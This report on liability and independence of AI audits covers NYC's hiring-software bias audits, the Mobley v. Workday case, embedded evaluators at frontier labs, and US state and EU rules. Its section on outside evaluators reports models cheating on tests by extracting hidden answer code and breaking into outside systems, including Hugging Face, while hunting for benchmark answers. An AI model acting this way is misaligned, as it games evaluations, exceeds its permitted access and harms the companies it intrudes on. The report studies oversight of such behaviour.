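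More audits appeared later. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found five companies' results by mid-September 2023. By early November 2024, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) had collected 116 audits, though they describe great difficulty finding and archiving them. The city has no central register, so researchers have to search employers' websites one by one. Counting audits may also miss part of the law's effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the software altogether, even without enforcement.

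### The Comptroller's audit and later changes

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one instance of potential non-compliance, and that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 that the department had missed.

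The word "potential" is needed because the Comptroller's staff faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. The comparison still reflects badly on the department, which had relied on complaints. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, which often left applicants unaware of it.

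DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. By December 2026 there appeared to be no public evidence of a large increase in fines, and the audit requirements do not seem to have changed. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how such tools affect employees.

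Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes state bills that would spread responsibility further by letting applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers. Illinois regulates the outcome. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of its use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Under such a rule, the hotel chain could not defend itself merely by producing an audit that never looked at disability.

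### The software vendor as the employer's agent

Local Law 144 doesn't cover vendors, but older federal laws against discrimination may. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American business software company. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

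The court dismissed his first complaint but let him revise it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) that the revised case could proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Several appeals courts had held that a company can be liable in its own right if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as hiring or running employee benefits. Judge Lin treated rejecting applicants as such a function. She found nothing in the laws that distinguished delegating it to software from delegating it to a person.

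At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sold a tool rejecting everyone who had attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. The lawyer agreed that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If the vendor were exempt too, it seemed nobody would be liable. She thought Congress had included agents in the definition of "employer" to close this kind of gap.

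Her reasoning does not cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes those over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program has taken no part in the decision. An email provider that carries a rejection letter is not an agent either. The same reasoning would probably exclude a bias auditor, which calculates ratios from past results and rejects nobody.

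Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The main surviving claims concern disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Because the case was at an early stage, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

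### What Workday now disputes

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2025 Judge Lin also included applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

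More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer chooses which features to switch on, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined.

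Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because most job applications fail and we would expect many rejections from both groups. A useful comparison would need each group's rejection rates by age. Workday says the data handed over in the case does not include applicants' ages, which makes such a comparison difficult for either side.

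The argument that recruiters make the decisions is more important. If it is true, Workday looks less like an agent. The same argument takes an employer outside Local Law 144, which applies only when the software's output has a dominant role. An employer that makes this argument avoids the audit and helps its vendor's defence, but becomes the obvious defendant if the decisions are discriminatory.

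Judge Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday really acted as an agent, whether its software disadvantaged any group, or whether thousands of applicants can pursue the case together. The agency ruling comes from one trial court, so other courts need not follow it.

### Would a good audit protect a defendant?

No defendant appears to have won or lost a discrimination case because of a Local Law 144 audit, and Judge Lin's 2024 ruling did not rely on one. The required audit categories do not include age or disability, so an audit confined to them would do little to help Workday against those claims. It could matter more to a claim about race, where a ratio well below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs show a disparity and a ratio near 1.00 would help the defence.

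A pooled audit could also weaken a vendor's position in court. Workday argues that its customers set up the software so differently that a court would have to consider each job separately. A vendor that advertised one impact ratio for all its customers would find that harder to argue, because it would have treated the software as a single product with a common effect. If the effect does vary as much as Workday says, an employer can learn very little about its own hiring from a pooled ratio.

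The required notices might be more useful to applicants than the audits. Workday argues that most of the 15,000 can't show that its AI ever scored them. A notice from the employer would help them show this, but the students found notices from only 13 of the 391 employers.

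## Outside evaluators at frontier laboratories and the first audit laws

New York City requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use certain hiring software. Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have mostly chosen their own outside evaluators and decided what to show them. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their offices. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit.

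### Ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested the model before release. Anthropic also published a system card, a long document in which a developer describes its own tests of a new model. On the same day, METR (2026) published a summary of its work, in which it examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Evaluators worry about this because AI that builds better AI could advance faster than the safeguards around it.

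| | Anthropic's system card | METR's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A wide range of internal tests | Mainly five tasks, run over ten business days through a remote connection to the model |
| Effect on AI research | No sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace because of AI | Preliminary evidence, not meant to check any threshold in Anthropic's policies |
| Risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions | Low | Not assessed |
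| Control of the text | Anthropic | METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". A reader could easily take this to mean that an outsider had confirmed the model was below Anthropic's threshold, but METR had said it was not checking that. METR supplied evidence, and Anthropic decided to release the model. As in the hospital example, each organization's statement can be accurate and still leave the buyer with a false impression.

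Three weeks earlier, in its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An evaluator who relies on the developer's account can notice an implausible claim but would struggle to notice that the developer had left something out.

OpenAI's system cards also include results from outside evaluators. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long. About two of those pages cover the UK AI Security Institute's alignment evaluation, and less than one covers the one by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

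### Warnings that changed little

An outside evaluator can find a warning sign that no one is obliged to act on. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI disclosed that this model and a research prototype had broken into Hugging Face while looking for a benchmark's answers.

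METR did not predict the break-in, but it had described the same motive behind cheating inside a test, a much less serious act than attacking another company. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement that made its post subject to approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

Evaluators can be reassured by a lack of known incidents when one has gone undetected. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during an Irregular test in January, and Anthropic discovered the break-in only in August. METR's statement remains accurate because it was about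 public use, but its confidence depended partly on an incomplete incident record. METR correctly suspected that there might be more undetected misbehaviour.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses only internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see from outside. Apollo had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer embedded evaluations. METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that late testing can reveal a dangerous tendency, but such testing couldn't have shown METR how OpenAI had set up the internal test from which the models escaped.

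### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

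Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The arrangement is weaker than bank supervision, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners and a regulator can penalize the bank for what they find.

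METR soon published findings less favorable to Anthropic than its September summary. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

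METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make these judgments because it had read the private report and extensive internal data, which ten days of remote access would not have allowed.

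METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The assessment also states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. METR may have done this work under a separate agreement, but outsiders should not assume that the October terms cover everything METR publishes about Anthropic.

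METR also continued to publish limited evaluations. On 9 November, it released observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made on 23 September (METR, 2026). It advised readers to consult its more recent, deeper assessment for its broader view, so the summary had already been superseded when it was published.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

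The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
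| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to undermine efforts to control them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company may have removed | Narrow categories, as announced in October | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | No company veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
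| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use, but people who rely on the model remain exposed to it in the meantime.

Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That work may well make the models safer, but an evaluator whose main audience is the developer does little for others who have to rely on the models.

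Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo's terms require assessors to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. This restriction matters because an employee who knows about a hazard may be the least willing to discuss it with management listening.

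### Better informed, but answerable to whom?

Payment creates a smaller conflict of interest for outside AI evaluators than it did for the rating agencies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR's pre-release evaluations of Claude were also unpaid, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. These evaluators still depend on developers for access. If an evaluator could lose its next invitation over a critical report, it has a reason to soften its findings even though the developer doesn't pay it.

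The new arrangements make developers somewhat more accountable. Anthropic must now expect METR to compare its public statements with its private ones. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise disputes about access with that committee. Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers can judge whether a gap in Transluce's work was its own choice.

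The evaluators are mostly just better informed. If METR overlooked an obvious danger in Anthropic's files, it would lose credibility, but none of the announced terms appears to offer anything to the people harmed. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR once asked people not to consider that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight.

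Better access could increase an evaluator's legal risk. A team that has read the incident records would find it harder to claim that it had no way to see a hazard than a tester with ten days of remote access would. In *Meneely*, the swimming pool association's own study helped the paralysed diver win. An evaluator worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer less access, which is one reason to consider giving evaluators some legal protection.

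### What four levels of assurance would allow an auditor to say

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What an auditor might conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Standard tests found no glaring danger in this system | Gaps between documents and practice, or anything hidden on purpose |
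| 2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

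They recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the third and fourth were not yet feasible. METR's ten days with Opus 5.5 fit the first level at best. The embedded teams have some of the access expected at the second, although six weeks is short for that level.

In the Irregular incidents, a first-level auditor would probably have accepted that the test network was offline, because she largely relies on what the company tells her. A second-level auditor looks for gaps between policy and practice and might have found the open connection, but only if she had sampled that network.

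Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the overall risk. In one form, the components are safe but the system assembled from them is not, which fits the kidney patient's case well. They propose auditing the developer as a whole company. That would help with models used only internally, but the fault that hurt the patient was in the hospital's app, so even a perfect audit of the developer could have missed it.

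From the second level up, a lead auditor coordinates any subcontractors and takes responsibility for the work. This would address a problem that Davis, Martin and Moon found in joint audits, where it was often unclear who was responsible for the outcome. At the third level, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, that could revoke a careless firm's accreditation.

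Brundage and colleagues are cautious about developers paying for their own audits. The first level requires only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. The second adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and bars auditors from depending too heavily on one client. Only the third requires someone other than the audited company to pay, so developers could keep paying at the first two levels, which Brundage and colleagues thought achievable in the near term.

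Their most specific proposal on liability is that an auditor who leaks a developer's confidential information should face contractual liability and professional sanctions. Leaks are a real risk, since METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information was accessed. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could benefit from the legal protection they propose for auditors. The proposal may still be good, but someone other than the auditors should decide what counts as best practice.

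### Who controls the equipment

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an independent evaluator must be able to use its own judgment and publish without undue influence, run and repeat its tests, and continue them over time. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, funding and models the test requires, and an evaluator may have one without the other.

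Researchers examined documents on 12 African evaluation projects and on three joint exercises by an international network of ten government AI safety institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the test but did not control the resources never achieved more than partial independence. In the joint exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but no document shows it running a model. Documents can omit work that people did, so the findings describe the recorded division of labour.

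By this standard, OpenAI's embedded assessors are only partly independent, because OpenAI provides the models, equipment and building, and decides whether to grant further access. At Anthropic, METR has more independence in publishing but depends on the company for resources to a similar degree. The distinction also helps to assign responsibility. An evaluator that designed a good test has a fair excuse if someone else ran it incorrectly, provided the evaluator did not claim to have checked the results.

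### Publication duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including their approach to using third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

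Developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law does not set qualifications for evaluators or penalise them for poor work. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state might therefore be able to act against a developer that falsely claimed an evaluator had cleared its model.

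The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, so one patient's kidney failure would not count. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most kinds involve death or physical injury, so the intrusions during Irregular's tests would probably not have qualified.

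New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws place these duties on the developer.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, so no court has yet considered a faulty audit under it.

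The developer must be audited, so a developer that skipped the audit would be the obvious one to penalise. Responsibility for a careless audit is harder to assign, because the developer can say that it hired an independent firm as the law required, much as an employer in New York City can point to its bias audit. Someone hurt by the model would then have to consider suing the auditor for negligence.

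She might have a better chance than the victims of a voluntary evaluation, because the *Restatement* has a wider rule for people with a public duty to supply information. But a court would have to decide that the auditor, and not only the developer, has such a duty. If she were physically injured, that rule would not help, and she would still have to show that the auditor had undertaken to examine whatever hurt her.

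Under Illinois's Public Accounting Act, an outsider generally cannot sue an accountant for a careless audit unless the accountant knew that the client's main purpose was to benefit or influence that particular person. The rule covers licensed accountants, so most AI evaluators could not invoke it directly, but they could ask for similar treatment. Members of the public would rarely pass such a test, even though a compulsory AI audit presumably exists for their benefit.

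### Legal protection for developers that pass

Some proposals would reward developers that pass an outside check with protection from lawsuits. The best-known is California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In an early version, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The attorney general could have revoked the licence of a body that did its job badly.

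SB 813 does not appear to have become law by 30 November 2026, when California's two-year legislative session ended. Bills not passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

Supporters such as the non-profit Fathom see such protection as a way to get developers to accept strict checks without waiting for a large new regulator. Specialist bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Developers would also know in advance what counts as reasonable care, which a jury might otherwise decide only after an accident.

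The main objection is that the protection matters most when the certifier has missed something. Suppose certified models would have caused 100 serious accidents without any checks, and certification prevents 80. The victims of the other 20, who were hurt by hazards the certifier missed, would lose their claims against the developer. Society might still be better off if no other policy would have prevented the 80. But the developer would have less reason to look for the remaining hazards itself, and certifiers that compete for developers' fees would have reason to be lenient, as the rating agencies did.

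Ohio has used a milder version for data breaches since 2018. A business has a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. The business must prove in court that it conformed, so a mistaken certificate would not be enough. Legislators could adapt this for AI by treating a certificate as rebuttable evidence of reasonable care. A patient would keep her claim if she could show that the certifier never tested the relevant feature, but she would need access to the certifier's records to find out.

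## European Union law: conformity assessment and product liability

The new American audit laws apply only to a few very large AI developers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more companies because it regulates AI systems according to their use. Anyone who sells a high-risk system must first show that it meets the Act's requirements, sometimes with an outside assessor's approval. A separate directive on defective products makes manufacturers pay for injuries even if they were careful, but it does not make their assessors pay.

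### Duties of the seller, the hospital and their suppliers

Suppose a European software company builds the assistant from the hospital example on another developer's language model and sells it to hospitals under its own brand. The app still drops the oldest entries from long records. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and biometrics (identifying or classifying people by their physical features). Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. The assistant probably belongs to the second group, since software that gives individual medical advice is generally a medical device and usually needs a notified body's approval.

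Before selling the assistant, the software company must manage its risks, document how it works and test its accuracy. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists related steps, including a declaration of conformity, the CE mark, registration where the Act requires it, and corrective action if problems appear.

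The hospital also has duties as the deployer. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, maintain data quality, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, often meets deployers who think compliance is "the vendor's job".

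If the instructions warn that the assistant cannot read long records, the hospital has to account for that limit. If they omit the warning, the hospital can follow them perfectly and still endanger the kidney patient, and the provider then bears most of the blame.

Article 25 of the Act also requires a supplier of a model, tool or service used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it will supply. The preamble to the original Act mentions testing and evaluation among the purposes of such tools, so a testing firm may need an agreement too. Publicly available open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

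*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for breaking this rule. The fines apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not mention testing firms. A testing firm might therefore have a duty to sign an agreement but face no fine for refusing.

If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the customer access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should make that change. The provider can therefore withhold the information most likely to reveal a hazard by including one sentence that rules out the change.

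### When the provider may assess itself

The table combines the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the Omnibus amendments.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education and other listed uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies recognised EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
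| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, usually a notified body |

The EU lets providers of hiring software assess it themselves, whereas New York City requires an outside audit. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified notified bodies.

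When a system is both a regulated product and on the list of sensitive uses, the product's conformity assessment procedure applies. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is on the list. Its provider may self-assess unless the software is also a medical device that needs outside approval, in which case a notified body must assess it.

The AI Act leaves gaps by relying on older product law. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even dangerous ones. An AI safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, so its provider does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

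Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, also found that for some products a notified body could examine the AI system without examining how the company managed quality. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have allowed some assessors to examine the company without testing the system. The final text requires them to consider both the company and the system.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body reads the technical documentation and can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run its own. It can see the training and test data where relevant, but can examine the trained model only after every other reasonable method has failed. It also audits the provider periodically.

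TÜV Rheinland could choose whether to test PIP's implants, so a duty to test is an improvement. But the duty begins only once the assessor is dissatisfied. She would struggle to defend never asking for a test with a long record if the documentation mentions the limit on record length. But if it omits the limit and all the tests used short records, she might reasonably be satisfied and miss the fault.

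### Independence, subcontractors and insurance

A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The European Commission's *Article 31* page adds that the body's managers and assessors may not help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems. It also may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgment. A testing firm that helps developers fix their models would therefore have difficulty becoming a notified body.

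The provider chooses the notified body and normally pays it. The provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This stops it from applying to several at once, but would not, on its own, stop it from applying to a second after the first had refused.

Notified bodies may subcontract work if the provider agrees. They must ensure that the subcontractor meets the same requirements, and they take "full responsibility" for its work, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*.

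Each notified body must also carry "appropriate" liability insurance unless its home state assumes the liability. Article 31 sets no minimum amount. The insurance helps a patient only if she has a valid claim against the notified body, and the Act does not give her one.

A notified body that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to providers and deployers (*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

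For a biometric system built on its provider's own general-purpose model, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment. It delegates the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, although the provider pays the body directly. If that body were careless, an injured person might try to claim against the EU itself. The Omnibus does not address such a claim.

### Liability arrives before the assessments

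The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. The technical standards were late, and many states had not set up the authorities they needed.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new product liability rules begin to cover newly marketed products |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the listed uses, such as hiring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies approved under older product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
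| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. The seller can keep selling new units of the same type and model. If the software company launches its assistant in 2027, private hospitals could still buy an unchanged version years later without any assessment under the AI Act, though medical device law would apply throughout.

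For almost 20 months, then, the new liability rules will cover AI medical devices while the AI Act's requirements for them do not yet apply. A patient injured by a device launched in that period can claim compensation, but she can't cite a breach of those requirements as evidence of a defect.

### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the assistant. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and test them against attacks, but the Act does not require an outsider to do this work. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further for developers that sign it.

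Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

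After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators adequate free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. This promise is valuable, given that METR had to let OpenAI's communications staff approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

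The Code is voluntary. The Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a developer has complied with the Act. A developer can use the Code to show how it meets its obligations, but regulators can still disagree. The Code gives an injured person no claim against an evaluator who missed a hazard.

### What the new directive changes for victims

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software now expressly counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

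A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, her damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Because AI systems are hard for an outsider to examine, the directive also helps her with the evidence:

- If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
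- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

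The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. The directive provides for disclosure only between the claimant and the defendant, so the patient could obtain a notified body's report from the software company's files, but not the notified body's own working papers. National rules may give her another way to get those.

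Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to non-professional property, or lost or corrupted non-professional data. The businesses that AI models hacked during Irregular's tests would therefore have no claim, and neither would someone whose AI agent made a bad payment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises this limit, noting that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

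### Testing the evaluation chain against the list

The directive lists the businesses that can be liable, mainly the manufacturer of a defective product and the manufacturer of any defective component that caused the product's defect. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable if it cannot name any of these businesses, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

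| Member of the chain | Liable under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software company that sells the assistant | Yes | It is the manufacturer |
| Developer of the language model | If the model itself is defective | The model is a component |
| Hospital | Usually not | It counts as a manufacturer only if it builds the app for itself, brands it as its own or substantially modifies it |
| Notified body or auditor | No | It does not make, import or distribute the product |
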